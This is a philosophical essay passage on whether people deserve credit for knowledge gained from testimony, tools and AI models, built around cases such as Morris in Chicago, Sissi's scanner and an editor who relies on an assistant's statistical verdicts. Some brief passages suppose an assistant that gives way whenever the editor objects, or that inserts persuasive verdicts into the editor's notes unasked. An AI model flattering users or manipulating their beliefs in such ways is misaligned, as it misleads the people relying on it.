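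Palermos explains why this should bear on whether a belief is justified. If a process cooperates with the rest of someone's thinking, the person monitors it without having to attend to it, and would notice and respond if it went wrong. They can then rely on it by default, without knowing why it works or even having an opinion about whether it does, as nearly everyone relies on memory. But this justifies the belief only if the person would in fact notice if the process went wrong, just as a lack of complaints about a source is evidence that it is reliable only if you would have heard about its failures.

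Pritchard uses another set of temperature cases to explore how integration comes about. Since birth, Tempo has had a device that registers the surrounding temperature, and everyone in his society finds it natural to consult one. He can know the temperature without knowing that the device is reliable. A second man wakes from a coma with the same device implanted and, through no fault of his own, is unaware of it. At first he doesn't know the temperature, because such a change requires him to reflect on whether he can trust his new beliefs. Pritchard thinks the man may well know it after three years, because the device's outputs have generally agreed with the beliefs he forms in other ways, and he would have noticed if they hadn't.

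A person can integrate a new source either by finding out about it, as Alvin did, or by relying on it over time while their other beliefs keep it in check. The editor in Tested took something like Alvin's route, although they know only that the assistant is reliable, not why. The editor in Habitual has relied on the assistant over time.

### Palermos's feedback loops

Palermos's 2011 paper sets a more demanding standard for a resource to become part of someone's cognitive system. It keeps the extended mind literature's conditions of regular use, automatic endorsement and easy access, and adds continuous reciprocal causation, which means that what the person does with the resource must continually feed into their next step.

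Palermos borrows this idea from the mathematics of dynamical systems. If *x* is the state of the person and *y* is the state of the instrument, their changes over time have the form

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *y*) and d*y*/d*t* = *g*(*y*, *x*).

Each equation contains the other system's state, so neither can be solved alone, and it makes sense to treat the two as one larger system. With a thermometer on the wall, the second equation no longer contains *x*, because nothing Temp thinks or does affects the reading.

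A telescope passes the test because the observer moves it, adjusts the lenses, sees a shape, and moves it again in response to what the shape looks like. The equipment used by Travis, who is blind, also passes. A small camera on his sunglasses turns images into patterns of touch on his tongue, and after five years of practice he moves his head, perceives a chair, walks over and sits down. A phone book fails, however often somebody uses it, because its numbers would have been the same whatever the reader did.

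Palermos argues that the process Travis deserves credit for using must include the camera, not just his training. If the camera were faulty, Travis could find the chair only by luck, however skilled he was, whereas an untrained person with a working camera would eventually learn to find it. The camera is what makes Travis's beliefs sensitive to where the chair is.

Pritchard thinks that once Temp has learned about the helper, he has integrated the process into his cognitive character. Palermos agrees that Temp now knows the temperature, but denies that his cognition is extended, because information still flows only from the wall to Temp. So a source can apparently give someone knowledge without being part of their mind. Adam Carter and Jesper Kallestrup accordingly distinguish metaphysical integration, which makes a process part of a person's cognitive system, from epistemic integration,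 which makes it fit to give that person knowledge.

This helps the editor in Habitual, because asking an assistant a single question is usually more like reading a thermometer than using a telescope. If credit required Palermos's loops, the editor would be unlikely to earn it. But the editor could know the assistant's weaknesses very well, and reject answers that fit badly with everything else they know, without affecting how the assistant reaches its answers. Tomczyk (2021), in *Knower at Risk*, considers authenticity, integration and reciprocal causation as conditions for protecting the agency of people who use cognitive aids, and rejects only reciprocal causation.

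Feedback loops do not guarantee reliability either. In a long conversation, an editor's objections change the assistant's next answer, which changes the editor's next objection. If the assistant gives way whenever the editor objects, the exchange will end where the editor wanted it to, despite all the feedback.

### The baggage screener

Vaesen (2011), in *Knowledge without credit, exhibit 4*, argues that technology can give people knowledge for which they deserve no credit. The example is Sissi, who has spent her life inspecting baggage on an airport X-ray scanner. Dangerous objects are extremely rare, so inspectors spend hours looking at harmless items, and their performance drops by almost 50 per cent after half an hour. Newer scanners keep inspectors alert by occasionally adding a fake image of an illegal object. When an inspector clicks on a fake image, a message appears identifying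 it as a test. If no message appears, the threat is real.

Sissi's airport has installed the new scanners on the initiative of her supervisor Joseph, an engineer who helped design them. One day she spots a bomb in a suitcase. She would have missed it with the old scanner.

Vaesen thinks Sissi obviously knows that there is a bomb in the suitcase. But her abilities are the same as they were under the old system, so the scanner explains why her belief is true rather than false. Greater attentiveness among inspectors would likewise be a poor explanation of why airports had become better at finding bombs. Sissi is responsible for having a belief about the suitcase, but that belief is true mainly because of the scanner and Joseph.

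Vaesen considers the reply that Sissi and Joseph could share the credit, but a defender of the strong account needs the person's abilities to be the most important factor, or else the sheep case will count as knowledge. The remaining options are to treat the scanner as part of an extended Sissi, whose faculties would then explain her success, or to give up the strong account. Vaesen suggests that ability may still be an important factor whenever somebody knows something. This is very close to Pritchard's weak account, so Sissi is much less of a problem for Pritchard than for Greco. Vaesen warns that a mere requirement for knowledge will disappoint anyone who hoped to learn what knowledge is.

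Kelp replies that the problem is not specific to Sissi's scanner. Suppose she stays alert because Joseph has invented a drug that keeps inspectors vigilant. Nobody would call this extended cognition, but people's judgments shift in the same way. Her skill at spotting bombs stands out if we take her alertness for granted and ask how she found the bomb, but the drug stands out if we ask what changed at the airport. What stands out in an explanation therefore depends on what people are asking, but whether Sissi knows about the bomb apparently doesn't depend on that.

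Kelp offers two ways to defend the strong account. Greco can say that we call people knowers to pick out good informants. For that purpose, we care whether Sissi's way of finding bombs works and how she operates it, not who set it up. Sosa can avoid the question of which factor stands out, because he asks only whether the success manifests a competence.

Vaesen answered that this was still too weak to exclude Gettier cases. Kelp (2014), in a reply also called *Extended Cognition and Robust Virtue Epistemology*, therefore spells out what a competence involves. Following Sosa, Kelp distinguishes three parts of a competence, which are its basis in the person, the person's inner condition (such as being awake and sober) and the situation (such as normal wind). A success manifests a competence only if the inner condition and the situation are right. The situation is wrong for the archer whose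 arrow meets two gusts and for someone looking at a disguised dog. But a suitable situation can include suitable equipment. A very heavy bow might tire even the strongest archers within 15 minutes, while a lighter one would let them shoot well for hours. Sissi's new scanner is like the lighter bow because it keeps her in the state in which she is good at finding bombs.

This answer seems to work for Sissi, because she still has to see the bomb. It works less well for another of Vaesen's examples, a terrible archer called Franz who hits the target by pressing a button on a bow that somebody else has mounted and aimed perfectly. Franz, too, is reliable with that equipment, so he will get credit for the hit unless Kelp can explain why the mounted bow is not just very suitable equipment. The difference is presumably that a light bow or a new scanner lets a person use a skill, whereas the mounted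 bow makes the skill unnecessary. An assistant that kept the editor alert through a long manuscript would be like Sissi's scanner, while one that gives the editor the verdict is much more like Franz's bow.

Wheeler, in *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right*, adds that Vaesen's case has two unusual features. Sissi would probably have failed without the new technology, and it did not change her own abilities. By contrast, someone who looks up a fact on a reliable website might have found it in a book using much the same skills, and people who rely on a tool usually adapt to it. Wheeler concludes that Sissi may be an exception among users of technology. This is more reassuring about web searches than about AI assistants, since an editor who could not have found the statistical flaw alone, and who has learned no statistics from the assistant, has both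 features that Wheeler regards as artificial.

### The man who owned his memory

Wheeler's title refers to Calvisius Sabinus, a rich Roman whom Seneca mocks in one of his letters. Sabinus had such a bad memory that he would forget the names of Ulysses, Achilles and Priam. He bought expensive slaves, had them memorise the poets, and kept them at the end of his couch at dinner so he could ask them for verses to repeat, though he often failed to repeat them. He still believed that he knew whatever any of his slaves knew.

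According to Wheeler, Sabinus was right that knowledge belongs to whoever owns the abilities behind it, but wrong to think of that ownership as property. In Wheeler's view, a person owns an ability in the relevant sense when it is functionally integrated with the rest of their cognitive system, and this ownership is necessary and sufficient for credit. By this standard, the poetry was never Sabinus's, and a subscription to an AI assistant gives the editor a right to its answers but no credit for them.

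Wheeler leaves open exactly what functional integration is. Kenneth Aizawa describes a chemistry student, Otis, who misses every class, copies the textbook onto small cards, smuggles them into the exam and gets an A. When his tutor accuses him of cheating, Otis cites "The Extended Mind" and says that he knew the material because it was on his cards. Aizawa sides with the tutor, because Otis did not use the abilities that the exam was meant to test. Wheeler replies that Otis hasn't had the cards for long enough, but that an appeal might succeed if he had relied on them throughout his ordinary life.

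Both seem to have a point. Long use might make the cards part of Otis's memory, but the tutor can still ask which ability he has shown. An editor who has integrated an assistant could similarly deserve credit for being good at getting statistical questions answered, but not for statistical analysis. The first ability may be enough if the journal only needs correct verdicts.

Sabinus's slaves also differ from notebooks and cards because they knew the poems themselves. *How Far Can Extended Knowledge Be Extended?* argues that Pritchard's test of creditability has difficulty with cases where a second knowing agent, rather than an artefact, extends someone's cognition. A slave who knows the *Iliad* at least has a claim to credit that a notebook lacks.

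### Beliefs that bypass the person

Integration concerns how a source fits with a person's other ways of forming beliefs. The standard example of a source that is not integrated comes from Keith Lehrer, who imagines a man called Truetemp in whom a surgeon has secretly implanted a tiny thermometer and computer. The device gives him accurate thoughts about the temperature, which he accepts without reflection and never checks. Most philosophers would deny that he knows the temperature, and the lack of integration explains why.

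Carter thinks an explanation in terms of ability is incomplete. In *Autonomous Knowledge* (2022), Carter argues, partly through variations on Truetemp, that knowledge requires autonomous belief, and that whether a belief is autonomous depends on its history as well as the person's present state of mind. Autonomy still allows people to rely on others. In an earlier paper quoted by Tomczyk, Carter says that an intellectually autonomous person does so only up to the point where it would come at the expense of "her own capacity for self-direction".

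The case of the man who woke from a coma is hard to reconcile with a requirement about history. After three years his device agrees with his other beliefs, but he never chose it and still doesn't know it is there. If his beliefs about the temperature were not autonomous on the first morning, it is unclear why three years of agreement should make them so. Pritchard could answer that nobody chose their eyesight either, and that the man's control consists in being able to stop believing the device's readings when they conflict with other evidence, an ability he acquires over time.

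The editor is generally better off than Truetemp because the editor opened the assistant, asked a question and decided to accept the answer. An assistant would be more worrying, even if all its verdicts were true, if it added them to the editor's notes unasked or phrased them so persuasively that the editor could not seriously doubt them.

Tomczyk also shows how a person can be fully in control and still get no credit for the task. Someone who types two numbers into a calculator decides what to ask and when, but in Tomczyk's view we can't credit them with adding the numbers, because they only checked the result. Someone who takes a drug that improves concentration and then does the sum in their head has added them. Franz's bow and Sissi's scanner differ in the same way, and the editor who only asks for a verdict is like the person using the calculator.

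### ChatGPT and students' cognitive character

Cassinadri (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Technology-Education Tension*, considers what Pritchard's ideas imply for students' use of ChatGPT, specifically the GPT-3.5 version. Pritchard holds that the main purpose of education is to develop students' cognitive character. Students therefore need practice with the tools they will use in later life, but relying too heavily on those tools may weaken the abilities that education should develop, or stop them from forming. Cassinadri calls this the technology-education tension.

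Pritchard's solution is that a tool can become part of a student's cognitive character. A student who has integrated the tool has acquired an extended ability rather than handed one over to a machine. Cassinadri is open to this possibility but thinks it gives teachers little help. The extended and embedded views fit the same facts, and even philosophers who believe in extended cognition disagree about its conditions. Pritchard himself had admitted that extension may be rare, in which case it could not resolve the tension in most classrooms, and he set a further limit on it in 2018.

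Cassinadri therefore looks at how students use the tool, combining Pritchard's account of character with Fasoli's classification of cognitive artefacts. In one of Pritchard's examples, a person who trusts any web page that comes up happens to learn that whales are mammals. The belief is true, but the person has exercised very little cognitive agency and would pick up falsehoods just as easily from a worse website. Students do better if they select, compare and evaluate what they find and connect it with what they already know. They also need to learn how reliable their tools are, and why. A teacher can observe all of this without deciding whether the tool is part of the student's mind.

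### What the editor's habits would have to be like

The same approach works for the editor in New, who is in the position of the man on his first morning after the coma, except that the editor knows the new source exists and could easily find out about it. If the editor would have accepted a false answer just as readily, the success is not even significantly creditable to them.

Habitual use is harder to judge, because a year of it can produce either integration or mere familiarity. Suppose the assistant gives the editor 500 verdicts in that year and 25 are wrong. If statistical referees independently check one manuscript in five and the editor reads their reports, the editor should learn of about five of the mistakes. The editor might see from these that the assistant is bad at handling missing data, and begin to hesitate over verdicts that depend on how missing data are handled. If nobody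 checks, the editor will feel just as at ease after 500 verdicts but won't know which ones were wrong.

Pritchard's coma patient could check his device against the warmth he felt on his own skin. An editor often has no such check on a statistical verdict, since a journal that wrongly rejects a paper may never find out. So for the editor's success to be creditable, they must be disposed to notice the kinds of wrong answers the assistant actually gives, not just odd ones, and they must have acquired that disposition from cases in which they learned the truth. If the company replaces the model, some of what the editor has learned may no longer apply.

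None of this requires the editor to think about the assistant each time. In *What "extended me" knows*, Clark (2015) notes a dilemma. The more a tool seems like part of someone's mind, the less they seem able to use it with skill, since they no longer attend to it. Clark answers that unconscious processes can do the checking, in line with the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will encounter. An experienced editor might stop at a strange verdict before being able to say what is strange about it. But predictions are only as good as the feedback that shaped them, so this kind of checking would do little for an editor who had never learned of a mistake.

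Even a well-trained editor may contribute less than it seems. Suppose they catch ten of the 25 wrong verdicts and never reject a right one. Of the 490 they accept, 475 are correct, so their vigilance has raised the accuracy of their beliefs from 95 per cent to about 97. Palermos would say that the editor also deserves credit for recruiting the assistant and maintaining the arrangement, as an astronomer does with a telescope. But an astronomer's adjustments help determine what the telescope shows, whereas the editor's decision to consult the assistant does not make its answer more likely to be right. If the assistant improves until only one answer in a thousand is wrong, the same vigilance will explain almost nothing about why the editor's beliefs are true.

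## The view that credit for borrowed knowledge belongs to the source

Pritchard, Greco and Sosa disagree about how much of a success must be a person's own, but they all think that anyone who knows something deserves at least some credit for being right. Jennifer Lackey's *Why we don't deserve credit for everything we know* (2007) argues that this is false, and *Knowledge and credit* (Lackey, 2008) defends the argument against its first critics. People learn a great deal by being told things, and their beliefs are then often true because of somebody else's ability. If Lackey is right, the editor could know that the manuscript is unsound and deserve little or no credit for being right.

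### Morris in Chicago

Morris has just got off a train in Chicago and wants to find the Sears Tower. He asks the first adult who walks past, a lifelong resident who knows the city extremely well. She tells him that the tower is two blocks east of the station, and he believes her without hesitation.

Lackey thinks Morris clearly knows where the tower is. But his belief is true because the passer-by knows Chicago. Morris had the sense to ask an adult, and he heard and understood her, but he would have done all of that equally well if she had been mistaken.

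The case is especially awkward for Greco, who held that a knower's abilities must stand out in the explanation of why the belief is true. In *The Transmission of Knowledge* (2021), he recalls that Lackey aimed the objection specifically at his version of the theory. The objection first made him think about testimony, the philosophers' word for what people learn from being told.

One natural reply is to require less credit, as Pritchard does. Lackey argues that a weaker standard will also give credit to people in Gettier cases, whose justified beliefs are true only by luck. She calls this the Creditworthiness Dilemma:

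- If credit is strict enough to exclude people in Gettier cases, Morris doesn't deserve it either, although he knows where the tower is.
- If credit is loose enough to include Morris, people in Gettier cases deserve it too, although they lack knowledge.

The loose standard is logically consistent with the credit view. Someone can hold, as Pritchard does, that everyone who knows deserves credit and that some people who don't know deserve it too. But the credit view was supposed to explain what is missing in Gettier cases and why knowledge is worth more than a lucky true belief. It can't explain either if lucky believers also deserve credit.

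Lackey compares Morris with Fiona, who is in the same position as Henry among the barn façades and happens to look at the only real barn around. Fiona's eyesight does much more to explain why she is right than Morris's choice of a sober adult does to explain why he is. Both were lucky, Fiona in where she looked and Morris in whom he asked. The main difference, which neither of them had anything to do with, is that Chicago is a good place to ask for directions and Fiona's neighbourhood is a bad place to identify barns.

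A defender of the credit view can say that Fiona does know she is looking at a barn, as Sosa says of Henry. Lackey finds this hard to accept. If you can't tell a Siberian husky from an Alaskan malamute, you presumably don't know that the dog next door is a husky, even if it is one. Similarly, Fiona can't tell a barn from a façade. But the comparison with Fiona depends on the barn case, which people disagree about. Lackey's later examples are closer to the case of the disguised dog in the field, where almost everyone agrees that the person lacks knowledge.

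### Does Morris know where the tower is?

Riggs is surprised that anyone thinks so, and calls believing a random stranger without reflection "terrible epistemic practice". Morris doesn't need to believe her to act sensibly. If he has all day to look around, he can adopt the working hypothesis that the tower is to the east and start walking. If someone then mistakes him for a local and asks him the way, Riggs would expect a reasonable person in his place to reply that someone has just told them it is over there, and perhaps to add that they don't know whether this is right.

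That is a good test, since someone who had worked in the tower for years wouldn't talk like that. It doesn't quite show that Morris lacks knowledge, because people are often more careful about vouching for something to strangers than about believing it.

Lackey replies that she never meant Morris to be so gullible. In her view, people who learn from testimony must be sensitive to signs that something is wrong and have at least minimal reasons for trusting the speaker. If Morris would have believed someone who was obviously drunk, or who told him that the Sears Tower was in France, he wouldn't know where the tower was.

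But if an ordinarily alert Morris doesn't know, many other people don't know what they seem to know. If the woman next to you on a plane says that her name is Amanda and that she is a nurse from Albuquerque with three children, you probably couldn't tell if she were lying. A pupil in a first physics lesson can't judge whether the teacher is good at physics, and many three-year-olds can't tell a reliable preschool teacher from an unreliable one.

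Riggs is right that we get very little of our knowledge from random strangers, but the pupil and the three-year-old don't depend on them. Somebody has usually checked that the physics teacher knows physics. This makes the pupil better off than Morris, but the pupil neither did the checking nor worked out the physics. So a lot of ordinary testimony may be much safer than the testimony Morris received and just as hard to credit to the person who receives it.

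The editor's version of this case is new. By Lackey's standard, an editor who had never heard what AI assistants can do would have no reason to trust this one with statistics, and so wouldn't know that the manuscript was unsound. Few editors are in that position now. An editor with some general idea of what such assistants are good at is about as well placed as Morris, who has a similar idea about passers-by.

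### The reliable listener

Some theories of testimony require only that the speaker be reliable, and others also require the hearer to have good reason to think so. Greco suggested in 2007 that knowledge from testimony depends instead on whether the *hearer* is reliable, meaning able to distinguish good sources from bad ones. On this view, Morris knows where the tower is only if he has this ability, in which case his success is attributable to it and he deserves credit.

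Lackey asks how much the hearer must be able to distinguish. On a modest reading, Morris must be able to tell a sober person from a drunk one and a sensible answer from an absurd one. She agrees that he needs this ability for knowledge. It explains why he doesn't believe something absurd, such as that the tower is in France, but it doesn't substantively explain why he is right about exactly where the tower is.

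On a more demanding reading, Morris must be able to tell which of the sober, competent-looking adults outside the station are honest and know their way around. Lackey has this kind of ability with newspapers, having seen enough stories in *The New York Times* confirmed elsewhere, and enough ridiculous covers of *The National Enquirer*, to choose between them deliberately. Morris doesn't have it with strangers in Chicago, since he would have approached a plausible liar in the same way. If knowledge requires this ability, he doesn't know where the tower is, and you don't know Amanda's name.

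Riggs thinks a position between these readings is possible, because Morris chooses whom to ask and then whether to believe the answer. If he had approached a liar, he might have noticed that the man hesitated or had shifty eyes, and asked somebody else. Riggs compares this with buying a melon. If you choose one by its appearance, and you are right about how ripe melons look, your reasons help explain both why you bought a melon and why you ended up with a delicious one.

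How much your skill at choosing melons explains your picking a ripe one depends on the other melons on the stall. If nine out of ten are unripe, your skill explains a great deal. If 99 out of 100 are ripe, the credit should mostly go to the grower. Riggs is surely right that the world is not full of unreliable but utterly convincing informants. The more trustworthy the people outside the station are, the more plausible it is that Morris knows the way after asking one of them for directions. But it is also less plausible that he deserves much credit, because his ability to spot untrustworthy people has less to do with his being right.

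The editor in New also has less evidence than Morris for judging whether to trust the answer. The editor can't check an AI assistant for shifty eyes, and the assistant can word a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one. The editor could notice a verdict that made no sense, but would probably miss a fluent mistake about a statistical test.

### Doing enough

Riggs suspects that Lackey has confused deserving credit with deserving praise. A chess grandmaster trying to beat his nine-year-old, who learned the game that morning, will win with hardly any attention. Nobody will praise him, but the win is certainly attributable to him. So Morris may deserve credit even though he did very little.

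This answer addresses effort, and Lackey does sometimes stress the "absolutely minimal work" that Morris does, but the objection is about how much of the result his ability explains. The grandmaster beats his child because he is much better at chess, even though he barely needs to use his ability. Morris's ability explains very little of his result, and that would still be true if he had spent all morning working up the courage to speak to a stranger.

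Greco and Riggs also argue that people don't have to compete for a fixed amount of credit. Greco says that even another person's outstanding performance doesn't swamp your credit for a joint success, as long as your own efforts and abilities are "appropriately involved". Riggs gives the example of a child who falls into a swift river. You are standing downstream, see that the current will bring the child to you, and wait to lift the child out. The river contributed most to the rescue, but you undoubtedly saved the child, because being responsible for an outcome only requires contributing enough to it.

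Lackey agrees that people can share credit, as when two scientists do an experiment together or two birdwatchers combine what they know to identify a golden eagle. She denies only that Morris has done anything to earn a share. Greco's phrase doesn't settle this, because Fiona's abilities are also involved in her success, and to a much greater extent than Morris's are in his. If Greco thinks Morris's abilities are involved in an appropriate way and Fiona's are not, he has to explain why.

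The river isn't a very close parallel either. The child's survival depends on whether you lift it out, but the tower is two blocks east whatever Morris does, and whether he hears the truth about it depends on the passer-by. A closer parallel would be someone on the bank who takes the child from a swimmer's arms. That person has helped, and the child might not have reached dry land otherwise, but we would say the swimmer saved it.

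Riggs could rightly answer that the success in question is Morris's *having* a true belief, and that Morris would not have one if he hadn't listened. We therefore need to explain both why Morris has a belief about the tower at all and why that belief is correct.

### The quarterback's share

Sosa admits that the correctness of a belief based on testimony owes little to a hearer who only receives the information. But he thinks the hearer deserves partial credit, and that partial credit is enough for knowledge. In American football, a quarterback's touchdown pass is his own success and also part of what the whole offensive team can do. The hearer's competence in receiving testimony is likewise part of a larger social competence.

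Anyone who says that partial credit is enough must explain why people in Gettier cases don't have enough of it. Lackey illustrates Sosa's answer with Anya, whose colleague Nogot drives a Ford, wears a T-shirt saying he owns one and has shown her the sale papers. Anya concludes that someone in the office owns a Ford. She is right only because Havit, another colleague, owns one. Nogot's car belongs to his sister, and he forged the papers. Sosa says that Anya's reasoning helps to explain why she has her belief, but not why it is correct. She therefore doesn't get even partial credit for being right.

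Sosa (2026), in *La epistemología*, uses the archer and the two gusts to make the same point, that a belief should be assessed mainly by whether its correctness, and not just its existence, is due to competence.

This protects the credit view from the Anya case but seems to wrongly deny Morris credit. His trust in strangers explains why he has a belief about the tower, and the passer-by's knowledge explains why it is correct. Lackey made almost exactly this point in her 2007 paper, in a passage that Riggs quotes. She said that Morris's general beliefs about passers-by explain why he accepted any testimony at all, not why he accepted a true report.

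Lackey also doubts that Morris is much like a quarterback. He is more like one who knows not to throw the ball to an opponent or into the crowd, but has no idea whether the player he throws to is well placed to catch it. She also asks why the larger competence should be a social one. If Morris had asked someone who always confuses the Sears Tower with the John Hancock building, his belief would have been false, even though society would have been just as competent. Whether his belief is true depends on what the particular passer-by he asks knows.

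Sosa (2026) offers a way to measure the difficulty. He defines a person's degree of control over an outcome as the probability that they will succeed, given their constitution, condition and circumstances. Similarly, a coin that lands heads manifests a disposition of degree 0.5, and a die that lands on six manifests one of about 0.17. Competence requires enough control to pass some threshold. Outside a station full of helpful locals, Morris has a high probability of finding out where the tower is. In a town of practical jokers, that probability would be low, although his abilities would be the same. An archer's success also depends on circumstances such as the weather, but the archer still has to aim even when the weather is calm.

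### Two sheep and two jokes

Lackey offers three counterexamples to the claim that partial credit separates knowledge from luck. In Two Sheep, Nolan looks into a field and sees what appear to be two sheep. One is a sheep, and the other is a goat that the farmer has dressed up for Halloween. A second sheep is standing out of sight behind a rock. Nolan's belief that there are two sheep in the field is true and justified, but he doesn't know it. According to Lackey, he clearly deserves partial credit for it, because he did see one of the sheep. In Two Hires, which adapts Gettier's story of the ten coins, Bennett is likewise right about one of the two men who will get jobs and lucky about the other.

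Sosa could reply that Nolan deserves full credit for part of his belief, whereas Morris deserves partial credit for all of his. Lackey doubts that this distinction is clear enough to rely on heavily. Suppose you can see that a bird is a hawk, and an expert tells you that it is a Harris's hawk. We would naturally credit you with the "hawk" part of your belief and the expert with the "Harris's" part, yet this is an ordinary case of knowledge from testimony.

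Even so, Two Sheep does not seem a strong counterexample. Nolan's eyesight entitles him to believe that there is at least one sheep in the field, and he does know that much. Nobody's competence explains why he is right about the second sheep, whereas in the hawk case your competence and the expert's together explain all of your success.

Two Jokes avoids this difficulty because the belief doesn't divide into parts. Isabella is working on a long mathematical proof. After the first day her roommate Catherine secretly removes a negation sign from one line as a joke, and after the second day she adds one to another line. The two changes happen to cancel out, and on the third day Isabella reaches a true conclusion. For example, suppose a line should read −6 and Catherine deletes the minus sign. The next day Isabella doubles the 6 and writes 12, and that night Catherine puts a minus sign in front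 of it. The line now reads −12, as it would have without Catherine's changes.

Isabella does not know that her conclusion is true, since it turned out to be correct only by luck. But Lackey says its correctness must be at least partly attributable to her, because she would never have reached it without three days of careful, competent work.

A defender of Sosa can compare Isabella with the archer and the two gusts. The archer wouldn't have hit the target without aiming well either, and Sosa gives the archer no credit for the hit. Anyone who agrees about the archer will probably say the same about Isabella. Two Jokes therefore won't persuade a convinced follower of Sosa, but it does show that such a person must deny Isabella credit for the truth of her belief after three days of skilled work towards it, while giving Morris some credit after he asked one question.

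Sosa has since given a definition that allows for this. The correctness of the belief must at least partly manifest a competence of the person who holds it, and in doing so must *fully* manifest some competence, possibly a more complex one, that resides at least partly in that person. Nolan fails because no competence accounts for the second sheep, and Isabella fails because a pair of practical jokes is not a competence at proving things. Morris passes because his listening and the passer-by's knowledge of Chicago together account for his success. The man who confuses the two buildings is not a problem for the definition either, provided that the complex competence belongs to Morris and his informant and not to society at large.

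The definition appears to deal with Lackey's counterexamples, but it does so by requiring that competence account for the whole success, regardless of how much of that competence is the knower's. Morris can satisfy it while contributing almost nothing to the correctness of his belief. That may be fine for an account of knowledge, but it gives very little support to the idea that what Morris knows is his own achievement.

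### Crediting something larger than the person

Benjamin McMyler argues that people who learn something from testimony are only partly responsible for what they believe, and that this is compatible with the credit view. In his account, an essentially social ability best explains why the belief is true. He holds that the belief is fully creditable to that ability, but that the ability resides only partly in the hearer.

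If the passer-by sends Morris the wrong way, he can reasonably say that she told him to go there, and she is partly responsible. The editor can say that the assistant got it wrong, but the journal can't hold the assistant responsible in the same way. So if the editor is only partly responsible for an AI-aided verdict, it is unclear who is responsible for the rest. The company that built the assistant is one candidate, though it has never seen the manuscript.

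Page (2017), in *Defending virtue epistemology*, applies a similar idea to both testimony and extended cognition. Virtue epistemologists say that knowledge is success attributable to ability. Page notices that Greco moves without argument from this to the claim that knowledge is success attributable to the *knower's* ability. If we drop that assumption, we can attribute some successes to the abilities of a larger information system that includes the knower. Morris and the passer-by can form such a system, and so can Sissi and the airport scanner that helps her find a bomb. Morris and Sissi still have the true beliefs themselves.

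Kallestrup and Pritchard had called a similar suggestion "antithetical to the spirit of robust virtue epistemology", which they regard as a theory about individuals. Page replies that this is only how philosophers have happened to present the theory. Page seems right where knowledge is concerned, since success through ability doesn't require all the ability to belong to one individual. Page's view also has the advantage of not requiring the passer-by or the scanner to be part of anyone's mind.

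But on Page's account, Lackey is largely right about Morris. Morris's true belief is a success of the system, and his own abilities may have had little to do with it. The editor can belong to a system that is excellent at finding statistical errors, just as a bad player can belong to a winning team. Whether the members of such a system share in its achievement depends partly on whether sharing in it requires them to cooperate.

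### The dilemma and the four editors

In the Gettier version of the editor's story, the assistant reports a flaw that isn't there, but the claim happens to be unsound anyway. The reported flaw is real in the original story. In New, Habitual and Tested, the editor may do exactly the same thing both times, so the difference between knowledge and luck lies in what the assistant did. If what the editor did deserves credit when the assistant is right, it is hard to see why it doesn't when the assistant is right by accident.

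If told of a flaw that isn't there, the editor in Checked would instead look for it in the manuscript and fail to find it. In the original story, the assistant explains why the editor examined the independence assumption, and the editor's own statistical ability explains why the belief is correct. Morris's case is the other way round. Lackey's objection doesn't apply to Checked, because the editor no longer believes the verdict on the assistant's word.

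The Tested case is harder to classify. Lackey says that if she extensively researched someone's medical background and consulted that person because of their outstanding credentials, it might be appropriate to give her some credit for the truth of her resulting belief. She says much the same about someone who investigates all the experts on the Second World War before choosing one to ask. An editor who has scored the assistant on 200 cases has surely done as much to check their source.

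As with the melons, the research explains more in some situations than in others. Suppose the journal offers ten assistants, one that is right 97 per cent of the time and nine that are right 60 per cent of the time. An editor who picked at random would be right about 64 per cent of the time on average, so an editor who finds the good one by testing them has done a lot to bring about a correct verdict. If all ten are right 97 per cent of the time, the tests give the editor good reason for confidence but don't make the editor right more often. The work is equally conscientious in both cases and deserves equal praise.

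Even in the better situation, the tests explain why the editor has a good source, but not why this particular answer is correct. They support the assistant's verdict on any similar manuscript just as much. The editor was right that these authors had misused their test partly because the editor chose a good assistant, but a better explanation is that the assistant noticed the repeated measurements. This is presumably why Lackey allows only some credit here.

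Habitual lies somewhere between New and Tested. Page suggests that a person contributes more to a success the more their abilities add to its safety. Roughly, a belief is safer the less easily it could have been false. An editor makes some of their beliefs safer by learning from known mistakes which answers to distrust. An editor who has only grown used to the assistant does not, and deserves no more credit than Morris, even after a year.

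### If the source is not a person

A passer-by can deserve credit for knowing Chicago, but whether an AI assistant can deserve credit for anything is less clear. If it can't, someone might think the editor gets the credit by default.

Lackey's argument doesn't depend on the source deserving credit. Morris could instead read on a sign at the station that the tower is two blocks east. The sign would deserve no credit, but its accuracy would still explain why he is right, and he would have done no more than he did when he asked the passer-by. Vaesen's case of Sissi likewise involves a machine that gives her no information about the real bomb, and he presents it as another kind of knowledge without credit, alongside testimony.

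Lackey's 2007 paper also discussed innate knowledge, which people would have from birth if it exists. In a passage that Riggs quotes, she says that natural selection would best explain why an innate belief was true. Natural selection is not an agent and can't deserve credit, so nobody would. Lackey is therefore making two separate claims about Morris: that his own ability doesn't explain his success, and that the passer-by deserves the credit. Only the second requires the source to be an agent. The editor can fail to earn credit for a verdict even if the assistant can't earn it either. Some credit might go to the people who built the assistant, or nobody might deserve any.

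Riggs has a good reply about innate knowledge. The belief is attributable to the person because the mechanism that produced it, whatever it was, is the person's own. This reply applies to an AI-aided verdict only if the assistant is also the editor's own, in the way that Clark and Chalmers say Otto's notebook is part of his mind. The ability that explains the verdict would then belong to the editor.

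The claim that the assistant is part of the editor answers Lackey only if the argument for it does not assume the credit view. It would be circular to defend the credit view by arguing that the editor knows, that people who know things deserve credit, and that the assistant must therefore be part of the editor. Neither the comparison between Otto's notebook and memory nor Palermos's requirement of continuous feedback is circular, because neither involves credit.

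These independent reasons are weakest in New, the case where the credit view most depends on them. They are strongest when an editor and an assistant work through a manuscript together, but an editor who does that is already doing a good deal to make the verdict correct, and may deserve credit whether or not the assistant is part of their mind.

Page distinguishes technology that enhances a person's own abilities, such as glasses, from technology that supplies information from outside them, such as a computer, but admits that the distinction is somewhat obscure. An assistant that highlighted every sentence about sample size might count as enhancing the person's abilities, as glasses do. One that returns a verdict is much more like the passer-by who gives Morris directions, and who can hardly have become part of his mind in so short a time. The credit view therefore needs some other account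 of Morris, and that account will probably apply to the editor in New as well.

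## The view that human and AI share the achievement

Greco eventually accepted that Morris's true belief is not mainly his own success. In *The Transmission of Knowledge*, Greco argues that sharing knowledge is something two people do together, like giving a gift or passing a ball. Other philosophers have also stopped looking for one person who deserves most of the credit. If they are right, the editor might share credit for a correct verdict with the AI assistant, provided an assistant can deserve credit.

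### Telling as a joint action

Greco now thinks there are two ways of coming to know something. People *generate* knowledge when they find something out by their own competent efforts, and knowledge is *transmitted* to them when someone who has it tells them. As Ólafsson (2023) explains in *Unwanted knowledge transmission*, Greco holds that transmission happens just in case:

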